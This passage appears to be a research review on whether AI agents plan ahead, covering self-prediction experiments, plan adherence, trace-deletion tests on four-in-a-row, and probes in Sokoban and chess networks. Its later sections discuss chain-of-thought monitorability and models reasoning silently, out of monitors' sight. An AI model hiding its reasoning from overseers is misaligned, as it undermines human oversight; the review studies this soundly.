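*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found better evidence of self-knowledge by asking about single responses. In one task, a model read a creative writing request and had to name a particular word of the answer it would give, such as the third, without first writing the answer or reasoning in writing. Models were right between 38% and 60% of the time. Across the study's tasks, they generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

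This is a very short distance to look ahead. Naphade and colleagues describe predictions of up to the tenth word, but their detailed settings include only the first three. A model that begins most of its stories the same way could predict the third word from that pattern alone.

Another task asked about a more distant choice. Models read 196 ethical dilemmas, each with two options, and predicted which option they would choose after reasoning at length. Naphade and colleagues compared this prediction with the answer the model gave when asked to decide at once. They measured how far each was from the model's choices after reasoning, using

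D(p‖q) = p(A) · ln[p(A)/q(A)] + p(B) · ln[p(B)/q(B)]

Here p gives the probabilities of options A and B after reasoning, and q gives their probabilities in the prediction or the immediate answer. Smaller values mean q is closer to p. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its later choices than its immediate answers were.

But this measure heavily penalizes overconfidence. Suppose a model chooses option A 70% of the time after reasoning. An immediate answer that gives A a 95% chance scores 0.32, and one that gives B a 95% chance scores 1.50. A prediction of 50% for each option gets a better score, 0.08, although it contains no information about which option the model will choose. GPT-5.2 might therefore have done well just by predicting that it would be less certain after reasoning.

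These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Blandfort and Pawar, since a model could have some information about its next answer but little about its general tendencies. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that the evidence is mixed on whether models have special access to their own inner states.

### Predicting the next tool call

Engineers have a practical reason to study self-prediction in agents. If an agent can guess its next tool call early, a system can start running the tool while the agent is still thinking.

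In *Speculate While You Reason*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models skip their reasoning and immediately name their next call, including its exact arguments. Qwen3-4B was right 25% of the time on a question-answering benchmark and 37% of the time on an airline task. The best outside predictor, which saw the same record, was right 15% and 25% of the time. But the outside predictors were all smaller models from the same family, so the agent may have done better because it was more capable, not because it was predicting itself. A fair test needs an outside predictor at least as capable as the agent.

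Ji and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B to predict its own calls. Its average prediction accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 29% to 61%, while its task success rate rose only from 26.4% to 27.7%. A newer model may therefore predict its own calls better than an older one just because it has had more training in doing so.

Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked in *SPORK* when an agent's next tool call becomes predictable. Just after Qwen3-32B began to reason, they forced a copy of it to write a tool call immediately. The copy named the right tool between 75% and nearly 100% of the time, depending on the benchmark. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, it named the right tool 98% of the time but the exact arguments only 7.6%. Accuracy on the arguments rose to 61% when the copy had seen the first 80% of the reasoning, and to 97.5% when it had seen all of it.

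The kind of call is predictable from the start, but the model apparently works out the details while it reasons. Predicting the kind may not take much self-knowledge, because someone who always guessed "search" would presumably do well on questions that usually require a search.

All of these predictions cover only the next action. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also reports decoding longer sequences of upcoming actions from an agent's activations, but accuracy falls quickly for actions further ahead.

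### Do agents carry out the plans they declare?

An agent that writes a plan before it starts is also predicting its later actions. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* tested such plans with three language models on household tasks (ALFWorld), websites (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software repairs (SWE-bench Verified). Each model wrote a plan, which stayed in its input while it acted one step at a time.

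A program checked whether the agent had followed the plan's structure. It removed any text from the plan that didn't describe an action, then looked for each remaining step in the record of what the agent did. The agent passed if all the steps appeared in the declared order, even with extra actions between them.

On ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, agents kept to the structure in about 22–45% of runs, except for Gemma-4-26B on SWE-bench, which did so in 12%. On WebArena, the range was 42–68%. These figures are rather uncertain because it is often hard to tell whether an action matches a step. When two people judged the same 100 ALFWorld runs, they agreed on 71, and the program's judgments matched each person's about as well as the two people's matched each other.

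Agents kept to longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, the models preserved 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of plans with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some of this decline comes from the scoring, because a plan fails if a single step is missing, and longer plans have more steps to miss.

For Qwen3.6-35B on Mind2Web, a constant chance of completing each step as declared explains nearly the whole decline with plan length. The model preserved 31.5% of plans with four or five steps, which predicts about 19% for plans with six or seven, and the actual figure was 17.9%. On ALFWorld, the same calculation predicts about 23%, but the actual figure was 9.5%, so something about the longer plans made each step less likely to happen as declared.

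An agent may have good reasons to depart from its plan. In one ALFWorld run, an agent had to put two pillows on a sofa. It planned to find one, take it to the sofa and then look for another. When it found both pillows on an armchair, it tried to take them together. This sensible revision made the planned search for the second pillow unnecessary.

Testers could tell whether an agent is revising its plan or neglecting it by comparing runs with and without surprises. If an agent keeps to its plan in 90% of runs where everything goes as expected, but in only 20% of runs where it learns that a step has become pointless, it is probably revising the plan for good reasons. An agent that keeps to its plan in 40% of both kinds of run is probably not paying much attention to it.

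A stepwise agent can follow a written plan without planning internally, because the plan stays in its input and it can read the next line at each step. A prediction made during the original run would stay there too, and the agent could then follow it as an instruction. Testers can avoid this by questioning a copy of the agent.

The study also tested software that made agents carry out their plans. With DeepSeek-V4, this raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench. For the 92% result, the software had the agent write up to four plans, tried each from a fresh start and kept the run that a judge rated highest. Extra attempts don't explain all of the gain. When agents without plans got three attempts and the same judge, agents using the software still scored 12 to 38 percentage points higher on ALFWorld, depending on the model. But since the software made the agents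 follow their plans, their success is weak evidence that they could have followed them on their own.

### Predicting the environment

To predict its action many steps ahead, an agent usually has to predict what it will see in the meantime, which is a different ability from knowing its own policy. An agent that always restarts a server after an error can predict the restart without knowing whether it will help. Another agent might know what every command does and still not have decided which ones to use.

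In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained a language model to predict an environment's response to an action, such as the text that a command prints. The team then used the same model as an agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and looked for explicit predictions in its reasoning traces. After the training, the share of these predictions that matched what happened next rose from 69.9% to 78.3%, and the agent's success rate on the tasks rose from 33% to 40%.

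In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server rejected the list's address as unknown. Before the training, the agent wrongly expected that changing the server's delivery routes would fix this, and it ran out of time trying variations. After the training, it correctly predicted that the server would check the address before looking at the routes. It added the address to the server's known recipients and completed the task.

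The accuracy figures exclude turns on which the agent made no explicit prediction. The two versions may also have made predictions on different turns, so some of the improvement could come from easier predictions. Each prediction covered only one response. If an agent had to predict ten responses in a row, with the same independent chance of being right each time, its chance of getting them all right would rise from about 3% to 9% between the two versions. Real plans rarely depend on every response, but this shows how an agent that knows its own policy well could still fail to predict a distant action.

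An agent can also sound as if it has foresight when it doesn't. *Internalizing the Future* reports that training agents on examples of lookahead can teach them to imitate its form without making them reliable at predicting what will happen. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) points out that an agent may be able to state a plan that would reach its goal but not anticipate how its environment will change. Testers therefore have to check an agent's predictions against what actually happens.

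### A better test

A better test would ask for a particular action k steps later in the agent's current task. Suppose testers save 200 different migrations at command 100, and that each offers four equally good ways to carry out the switchover 80 commands later. They would then do three things with each saved run:

- Let the agent finish the migration 20 times from the same point, and record which method it chooses each time.
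- Ask a fresh copy of the agent which method it will use, and have it answer without reasoning in writing.
- Give the same record, including any notes and reasoning the agent can still see, to a different model of at least equal ability, and ask it the same question.

A language model recomputes its activations from the text in its input, so a copy given the same text should start with whatever plan the original had. Testers should ask about the switchover rather than "command 180", because extra commands to repair a mistake would change the numbering.

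The reruns show how consistently the agent chooses a method. If it picks the same method in 18 of 20 reruns, its agreement is 90%, and no single prediction can be right more often than that. If it picks each of four methods five times, even perfect self-knowledge won't help it predict which one it will pick.

The outsider should also make a second prediction after reading many of the agent's earlier migrations. This controls for habits that the agent knows about and the outsider doesn't. It is a demanding comparison. Blandfort and Pawar gave one model the record of another's past behavior, and the first model predicted the second better than the second predicted itself.

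Four agents might then produce these average results:

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across reruns | 90% | 90% | 40% | 90% |
| Agent's own prediction | 80% | 80% | 35% | 35% |
| Outsider, current run only | 35% | 35% | 33% | 35% |
| Outsider, with earlier runs | 40% | 78% | 35% | 40% |

Agent A seems to have settled on a method that nobody else can infer. It beats the better-informed outsider by 40 of a possible 50 percentage points. With 200 saved runs, the standard error of such a difference is about 4 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

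Agent B predicts itself just as well, but its lead over an outsider who knows its habits is only 2 points, well within the margin of error. Agent C hasn't settled on a method yet, so its poor predictions don't show a lack of self-knowledge. Agent D's later choice is nearly fixed, but the agent can't report it. It might have a plan that it can't put into words, or it might react later to some detail in the record that neither it nor the outsider recognized as important.

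Agent A's result would be good evidence that it can foresee its own choice, but it might do so by silently applying its habits to the later situation when asked. Blandfort and Pawar saw signs of something similar when models predicted how another named model would score on questions in various subjects. The predictions fitted the predicting models' own scores better than the other model's, so they had apparently worked through the questions themselves. Testers could check for this by asking Agent A what a different model would do from the same point. If it names its own later choice as often as when asked about itself, it is probably working through the task rather than reporting a plan. Even a genuine report is evidence of internal planning only if the foreseen choice affects what the agent does now.

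Testers can also ask the question at different points in the same migration. If Agent A does no better than the better-informed outsider at command 60 but does 40 points better at command 100, it probably settles on a method between those two commands.

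## Does the agent act on the futures it considers?

Agents that reason in writing often make predictions unprompted. Before command nine of the database migration, an agent might write that it should turn on a change log because orders arriving during the copy will otherwise be missing at the switchover. But a written prediction counts as planning only if the agent's choice depends on it, and the agent may have written this one just because similar explanations are common in its training data.

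To check whether an agent acts on the futures it considers, testers can work out what it would choose if it used its written predictions and what it would choose if it ignored them, then see which better matches its actual choices. They can also delete the predictions from the trace and have the agent choose again. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, used both methods with language models playing four-in-a-row.

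### Turning a trace into a tree

Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a line wins. Chen and colleagues chose this game partly because it is probably rarer in training data than chess, so models are less likely to have memorized good moves.

A tournament included 27 models, counting different reasoning settings of one model separately. Each pair played four games, 1,404 in total. Some companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the analysis covers the 14 models with full traces. These models produced 9,696 traces, one per turn.

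GPT-5 then converted each trace into a search tree. The model's possible first moves form the top level, the opponent's replies to each form the next, and so on. If a trace considers two first moves and discusses two replies to one of them, its tree has four entries. GPT-5 had to leave out squares that a trace mentions only to describe the board. A simple program that collected every coordinate, including these, found 18.1 per trace, while a person reading the traces found only 6.3 moves under consideration.

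GPT-5 produced the same tree as the researchers for 75% of the 140 traces they had also converted by hand. Most of the other trees were slightly wrong, typically by a single move.

### A win five moves away

Chen and colleagues illustrate the game with this position, in which Black (B) moves next:

| Row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | W | B | B | | | | | |
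| 1 | | | B | W | | W | | | |
| 2 | | W | | B | W | | | | |
| 3 | | | | | | | | | |

The obvious move for Black is row 0, column 4, written (0,4). It makes three in a row and threatens a fourth at (0,5), but White ends the attack by blocking there.

Black does better to play (0,5), which forces White to fill the gap at (0,4). Black then plays (3,2), threatening to win at (2,2), which would complete column 2, and at (1,4), which would complete the diagonal from (0,5) to (3,2). White can block only one, so Black wins on the fifth move, counting both players' moves. Starting with (3,2) also works. The obvious move rules out this double threat because White blocks at (0,5), which is on the diagonal.

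One move ahead, (0,4) and (0,5) look about equally good. Each puts three black pieces in a line of four with the last square open, and (0,4) is slightly nearer the center. A player has to look further ahead to see the difference.

### Four ways to use the tree

To find out how far ahead the language models looked when they chose, Chen and colleagues needed a score h(s) for any position s. Their score rewards pieces near the center and lines that already contain two, three or four of a player's pieces, and subtracts the same for the opponent. They combined it with four rules for choosing a move:

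- The no-tree rule ignores the trace and scores the position after every legal move.
- The myopic rule scores only the first moves that the trace considers, and looks only at the position right after each one.
- The full-tree rule scores the positions where the trace's lines of play end, then passes these scores back to the first moves.
- The discount rule blends the myopic and full-tree rules.

The full-tree rule passes scores back by minimax, which assumes that each player picks the best move for themselves:

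V(s) = h(s), if the trace goes no further than s

V(s) = max V(s′), if the model is to move at s

V(s) = min V(s′), if the opponent is to move at s

Here s′ stands for the positions that the trace considers next. The discount rule replaces the last two lines with

V(s) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · [max or min of V(s′)]

so γ = 0 gives the myopic rule and γ = 1 the full-tree rule. Under every rule, the chance of choosing a move is proportional to exp(V).

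Suppose Black's trace in the position above contains the whole winning line, as well as the obvious move, (0,4), and White's block. Let h be 3.2 right after (0,4), 3.0 right after (0,5), 0.5 after White blocks the obvious move, and 20 for a win. Under the myopic rule, Black plays (0,4) 55% of the time. Under the full-tree rule, both of White's blocks against (3,2) lead to a win worth 20, so their minimum is 20 and (0,5) also scores 20. The obvious move scores only 0.5, so Black plays (0,5) almost every time. Positions like this one can therefore show which rule a model follows.

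### Deep lines, shallow choices

Most models didn't look far ahead in what they wrote. Their average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 moves, too short for the five-move win. Earlier research estimated that people look 4 to 6 moves ahead in the same game, and further as their skill increases. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from fitting a search model to people's moves, while the AI models' figure comes from their text.

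Models that considered more first moves tended to win more (p = 0.0025). Once Chen and colleagues controlled for this breadth, models that looked further ahead did not tend to win more (p = 0.82). This isn't strong evidence that depth makes no difference, because there were only 14 models and depth and breadth rose together.

Fitting the two rules to the models' choices gives better evidence. Chen and colleagues had enough data to do this for 13 of the models, and the myopic rule predicted every model's choices better than the full-tree rule did. On turns where only one of the two rules predicted the actual move, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The fitted value of γ was close to zero for all 13. The researchers also tested their method on simulated players that followed each rule exactly. For 12 of the 13 models, it identified the correct rule for both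 kinds of player.

They also repeated the analysis with a score that made fewer assumptions about which patterns matter. The myopic rule still fitted better than the full-tree rule for every model, but γ was no longer near zero for three of them: 0.21 and 0.44 for the two settings of GPT-OSS-120B, and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2. So some models may have given a little weight to the later moves they wrote about.

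One fitted parameter, the weight a model gave its opponent's threats relative to its own, predicted how often the model won. A stepwise player could learn to block such threats by habit, since it only has to detect them on the board.

The full-tree rule may also misrepresent a player that looks ahead. Suppose a model considers (0,5) and White's block in its trace, and also mentions (3,8) without considering a reply. The rule scores (0,5) after White has stopped the threat, but scores (3,8) before White has replied. It therefore tends to penalize the moves the model examined most closely, which are often the ones it plays. A model could use its lookahead in some other way and still look myopic in this comparison.

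### Deleting parts of the trace

A deletion test doesn't depend on a scoring rule. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 label each paragraph in the traces of three models. Some paragraphs described the board, some discussed a particular first move and what might follow (a "branch"), and some announced the final decision. The researchers then removed chosen paragraphs, gave each model its edited trace and recorded whether it played a different move.

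They always removed the final decision, since the model could otherwise just repeat it. Doing only this changed the move in 0.0–2.1% of turns. Removing more had these effects:

| Paragraphs removed besides the final decision | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest branch for a move it didn't choose | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Whole branch for the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
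| Chosen branch, except paragraphs about the first move | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Chosen branch, except paragraphs about the first move or the reply | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

The choice depended on the trace, because removing the chosen branch often changed the choice and removing another branch hardly ever did. But restoring the paragraphs that named only the first move eliminated most of this effect. Restoring deeper paragraphs as well lowered the rate of changed choices by at most another 2.1 percentage points. The models seem to have needed text discussing a move, but not text about what would follow it.

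However, a paragraph that names only the first move can still contain the result of deeper search. In the position above, a model might work through all five moves and then write, "So (0,5) wins by force." Under the labels, this sentence would count as being about the first move. The model could then keep choosing (0,5) because of its lookahead, even with every step of it removed. A stricter test would also remove such conclusions.

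The last row of the table also covers less than it appears to. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers restored only paragraphs that named the opponent's replies and no other moves. They left out a paragraph that went through (0,5), (0,4) and (3,2) together. The row above is therefore the best evidence from the experiment, because it shows that the models kept their move in at least 95% of turns without any of the deeper paragraphs.

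### Recomputing what is missing

A model might also reconstruct deleted reasoning. Chen and colleagues limited this by closing the edited trace and allowing only 64 more tokens, so the model couldn't write out the missing lines of play again, though it could still recompute them in its activations. When the whole chosen branch was deleted, the models still played the same move in roughly 40–68% of turns. Lookahead in the activations could explain some of these repeated moves, but so could habit or an obvious threat on the board.

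Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, point out that silent reasoning makes it hard to interpret any test that alters a trace. They studied questions in mathematics, logic and science, and left out those that a model could answer correctly without written reasoning. Testers could likewise leave out planning tasks that a model can solve without writing anything. If a model can find (0,5) that way, deleting its written lookahead is a poor test of whether it planned.

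Another test is to replace the agent's written reasoning and see whether it acts on the replacement. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) asked small Qwen models to archive unlocked files while a background process locked and unlocked some of them. The process announced which file it had changed, but not whether the file was now locked. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B aimed 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file at locked files, compared with 1.4–2.3% with reasoning. When given reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, the model acted on that reasoning even though its own history contradicted it.

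This is strong evidence that the text controlled the action, because the model would have given the other answer if it had silently recomputed it from the true history. But the text was about whether a file was locked at that moment, so the model was tracking the present rather than predicting the future, and the result doesn't show that the action depended on a plan.

Testers could use the same method for planning by taking reasoning from a board where White already has a piece on (3,2) and the trick with (0,5) fails. If a model is given this reasoning with the original board and stops playing (0,5), its choice depends on the forecast. However, *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) argues that replacement text can change more than the intended step, which makes it harder to tell what caused the new choice. Deletion has less of this problem, and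 using both methods would make the result more convincing.

### Reasoning written after the choice

The timing of a prediction matters too. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b find its way through a small maze with a key and a locked door. They stopped its reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction immediately. Its preferred direction changed six times on average before settling, at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. When the model announced its choice in the text, its preference had nearly always settled before then, typically 523 tokens earlier.

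Scalena and colleagues found a similar pattern on their questions, although the timing depended on the model. Gemma-4-26B often settled on its answer 13–23% of the way through the trace, and gpt-oss-20b 43–68% of the way through. The researchers then changed 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. The model kept its answer 61% of the time when the changes came before the point where it had settled, and 95% of the time when they came after, even though these later passages often seemed to recheck the answer.

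A tester who finds lookahead in a trace should therefore check whether it appears before the agent makes its choice. If the migration agent had already decided to turn on the change log when it first mentioned the switchover, the prediction came too late to affect that choice.

The step from a stated decision to an action causes fewer problems. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents almost always carried out the decision they stated. A program that searched their reasoning for the decision overstated the mismatch, at 26.4% for one model and 22.0% for another, because it often picked out an action that the agent had mentioned and rejected. Testers who extract plans from traces automatically could make the same mistake, so Chen and colleagues' check against hand-made trees is important.

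### Is a shallow choice a bad one?

Ignoring distant predictions can be sensible if they are usually wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest this as one reason for their result. Errors add up over a long line of play, so a model may do better by judging the position right after its own move.

Testers could check this explanation by fitting γ separately for forced and unforced lines of play, since forced lines are easier to predict. In the position above, for example, White has to answer (0,5) with (0,4) or lose at once. A player who ignores only unreliable forecasts should still act on forced lines like this one. If γ were high only for forced lines, the model would be planning selectively, but if it were near zero for both, unreliable forecasts would be a poor explanation.

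People also look only a short way ahead when a game is new to them. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) found that a cognitive model that searched one move ahead fitted their behavior slightly better than one that searched three moves ahead. Four-in-a-row is presumably fairly new to language models as well, so experienced human players may be the wrong comparison. The language models were still unusual in writing out deeper lines of play that seemed to have little effect on their choices.

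The study covers only one game, and its 14 models don't include the proprietary ones that played in the tournament, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Corrêa and colleagues found that some much newer models can write valid plans for puzzles where simple rules don't help. The result is therefore better evidence that written lookahead can fail to influence an agent's choices than that current agents don't plan.

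### What more reasoning shows

Many models have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much they write before answering. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B at medium and high effort. At high effort, it considered more moves and won more often. The network was the same in both cases, so the extra reasoning must have caused the improvement.

Higher effort changes several things at once, so we can't conclude from its effect that the model planned further ahead. The model may consider more first moves, follow each one further, or read the board more carefully. In the analysis with the more general score, γ was 0.44 at medium effort and 0.21 at high effort, so there is no sign that the extra reasoning made later moves count for more. Written reasoning also helped the models that Sinha and colleagues tested on running totals, a task that required no planning. Extra thinking steps help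 some Sokoban networks too, and researchers can look inside those networks to see what changes.

Testers could separate these effects by asking a model to choose between two moves, such as (0,4) and (0,5), at each level of effort. Some positions would contain a win on the next move, and others a win three or five moves away. If higher effort helped only with the distant wins, the model would probably be using the extra text to look ahead. If it helped just as much with immediate wins, more careful reading of the board would be a better explanation.

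High effort may also make plans easier to find, because it produces longer traces. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer traces typically make it easier to detect misbehavior from a model's reasoning.

### Planning that leaves no text

A test on traces can detect planning only if some of the planning appears in the trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a reason to expect this on hard tasks. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, so they need written text as working memory for long reasoning. A plan that is too long to work out without writing should therefore appear at least partly in the trace.

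But models are becoming able to do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how this ability depends on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining, meaning they predicted text better, were also better at reasoning without writing. Some changes to the network's design also improved this ability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning.

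GPT-6 Astra may be an example. According to draganover, it is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before each token. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers think the model does less of its reasoning in visible text.

More silent reasoning doesn't necessarily mean more silent planning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that models' activations generally contained little information about later steps of their reasoning, except on tasks with a regular structure. But in the puzzles that Xu and colleagues gave it, GPT-5.4 could look seven steps ahead without writing anything down, further than the five moves needed to win in the position above.

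Silent planning could also affect which moves a model writes about. Chen and colleagues found that when a model considered only a few first moves, knowing those moves made predictions of its choice much more accurate. The model may therefore make much of the decision before it writes about any move. It might include (0,5) because it has silently seen the double threat, or because leaving a gap is a familiar tactic, and deleting the text that follows wouldn't show which.

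As models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, a deletion test that finds no effect becomes weaker evidence against planning. A positive result is still useful, because if removing or changing a forecast reliably changes an agent's choice, and the same edit to irrelevant text does not, the agent was acting on that forecast.

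## Do measurements inside the network agree with the behavior?

A behavioral test of planning can detect lookahead where good habits produced the same choices, or miss lookahead that never affected the agent's actions. Behavior alone can't show how often either error happens, because an agent with enough stored experience can act like any planner. Researchers can check for these errors by running the test on a network small enough to examine, then looking inside it for a plan. If the two kinds of evidence agree, there is more reason to trust the test on agents that nobody can examine so closely.

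### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read information from a network's activations. To find out whether a puzzle-playing network has settled where it will push a box, they record its activations at many moments and label each recording with the direction in which the box later moved. A linear probe then learns weights w for each direction and computes

score = w · h

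where h is the list of activations. It predicts the direction with the highest score.

An accurate probe doesn't prove that the network has a plan. The probe may have learned to work out the answer from the position, and *Where's the Plan?* (2026) warns that a flexible enough probe can do well by memorizing its labels. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare them with probes given only the board or an untrained network's activations. Even then, the information may be present in the activations without affecting what the network does.

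An intervention checks for that effect. Researchers change the activations while the network runs, leave its input alone and watch what it does. The simplest method is to add the probe's weights to the activations, which raises the score for the chosen direction:

h′ = h + w

This is very close to a direct test of the definition of internal planning. A behavioral test can change an agent's prediction only by changing what the agent sees.

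### Sokoban from the outside

In the usual research version of Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. It can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there. Guez and colleagues trained a network that has a block of memory for each square and updates all of it three times before each move. The network showed all three signs of planning that they were looking for:

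| Sign | Result |
|---|---|
| Copes with new situations | Solved 99% of new levels; performance fell only 3.5% with seven boxes instead of four |
| Learns from little data | After training on 10,000 levels, did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on those, against 33.5 for a smaller version |
| Benefits from extra time | Solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels when made to wait before moving |

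The waiting periods consist of thinking steps, in which the network sees the same board again and its chosen move has no effect. These steps helped the better network but not a simpler network with memory. This suggests that the better network was still computing something useful, but it could have been reading the board more accurately rather than working out later moves.

### Plans inside the network

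In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the same design and probed it on hard levels. For each square, one probe predicted which way a box would next move from there. It correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

They then changed the activations just enough to raise a probe's score to a chosen level α:

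h′ = h + max(0, α − w · h) · w / |w|²

A score already above α stays the same, and any other score is set to exactly α. The table compares how well four probes predicted the future with how often these changes altered the network's action as intended. The F1 score measures accuracy, penalizing both false alarms and misses.

| Probe predicts | F1 score | Action changed, average | Action changed, best case |
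|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86% | 49% | 83% |
| Direction of the agent | 72% | 7% | 21% |
| Next box | 74% | 6% | 15% |
| Next target | 54% | 5% | 13% |

Probes can detect which box comes next from the network's activations, but changing that information hardly affects its behavior. The network seems to act on a plan made up of the boxes' routes. With probes alone, researchers would have found several candidates for the plan and had no good way to choose between them.

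The average is only 49% partly because the network tends to resist changes that would get a box stuck. The best-case figure allows for this by counting a success if any of the three alternative directions works without trapping the box. When the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually formed and followed a better plan.

Bush and colleagues tested whether they could make a similar network carry out a different plan from start to finish. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They wrote "never" into the memory for squares on the short route, and the direction of the long route into a single square at its start. When the routes were for the agent's own movement, it took the long one in 90–99% of levels, depending on which layer they changed, compared with about 28–34% after random changes of similar size. When the routes were for pushing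 a box, it took the long one in 56–81% of levels, compared with 4–32% after random changes.

The board was the same in both cases, so a fixed response to the board would have led to the short route both times. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the plan they decoded afterward also followed the long route, even though they hadn't written most of that route into the network.

The two groups disagree about how the network finds its plans. Bush and colleagues saw the network extend routes forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time, and drop routes that didn't work. They think this resembles a search that evaluates its options. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network holds several plans at once and picks the one with the highest value, though they have low confidence in this result. In either case the network plans, because its representations of later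 moves affect the move it makes now. But if it doesn't search among options, it isn't an optimizer in the sense that worried Hubinger and colleagues.

### Pacing

The Sokoban network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that this mostly gives it more time to plan. Because each step incurs a small penalty, the circling looks like a flaw, and an observer might take it as evidence that the agent doesn't know where it is going.

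They recorded 13,702 of these circles on medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five steps. On hard levels, the network's plan was worse at the start of a circle than at the same point in other games, with an F1 score of 51% against 68%. It then improved faster, by 0.96 percentage points per step against 0.60.

Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced individual circles with the same number of thinking steps, the network followed the route it would have taken after the circle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Networks trained with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving stood still more and walked in circles less.

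Some actions that look wasted may give an agent time to work out what to do next. This is a problem for any test that counts wasted actions, including the disruption test in which an agent carries on with a pointless step. For a language model, writing more text before acting would be a more efficient way to get that time.

### How well did the three signs hold up?

Of the behavioral signs, the benefit from extra time agreed best with measurements inside the network. Bush and colleagues gave their network five thinking steps and found that the plan they decoded from it became more accurate over those steps. They also saved a copy of the network after every million moves early in training. The copies whose plans were easier to decode gained more from thinking steps, so the plans and the benefit developed together.

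Taufeeque and colleagues looked at levels that the network solved with six extra thinking steps but not without them. Without the extra steps, the network put the first box on a target about four steps too early, which could make the rest of the level impossible. The extra steps let it avoid this mistake, which is much better evidence of planning than the overall gain in solved levels.

The evidence on new situations is more modest. Bush and colleagues could still decode sensible plans when they added boxes or made walls appear partway through a level. Taufeeque and colleagues used probes to choose their network's moves on larger boards, and it solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than its training boards in both dimensions. So the plans carry over to some unfamiliar levels, but good habits might too. The main experiments in both studies don't show whether planning explains why the network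 learns from little data.

Testing with extra thinking steps can also miss a planner, so a small gain from them is weak evidence against planning. Both groups report evidence of plans in a ResNet, a standard network that has no memory between moves in these experiments. Extra steps can't help it because it repeats the same calculation each time it is shown the same board. Even in the network with memory, the gain on medium-difficulty levels slowly shrank late in training. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that this network had learned on its own when to take extra time.

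### Chess is a warning

Two chess networks can play about equally well even when the evidence about their mechanisms is very different. In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, their own network was rated 2299 and Leela's move-choosing network was rated 2292, a difference well within the margin of error. Both played without explicit search, but the Ruoss network had learned from Stockfish's estimates, while Leela's had learned from games Leela played against itself.

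Researchers have found lookahead inside Leela's network, but neither playing strength nor puzzle scores can show whether Ruoss and colleagues' network also has it. That network solved 95.4% of a set of difficult puzzles and Leela's solved 88.6%, so a tester who used puzzles to measure lookahead would have ranked Leela's lower, contrary to the available internal evidence.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* describes the experiments on Leela. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook then gives checkmate on h4. The researchers altered the board slightly, choosing a change that affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network's. They ran Leela on both boards and copied the activations for one square at a time from the altered run into the original one.

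If Leela looks ahead, the square where White's next move will land should matter more than most, and it did. Copying that square's activations in one of the later layers lowered the log odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88 across the puzzles, which would take its probability from 50% to 13%. Copying the most influential unrelated square lowered the log odds by only 0.55, or from 50% to about 37%. The researchers also found a single connection that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the present one. In more than a tenth of puzzles, setting that connection to zero was enough to take the correct move from 50% to 18% or lower.

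The researchers selected these puzzles from a set of 900,000, keeping about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it didn't. Their result therefore shows that Leela can look ahead, but not how often it does so in an ordinary game. Cruz found that a probe for the seventh move was not very accurate, though it was more accurate than one trained on a random network. Leela also seems to consider more than one line of play. When Cruz disturbed the squares that mattered to one winning line, Leela often switched to the other.

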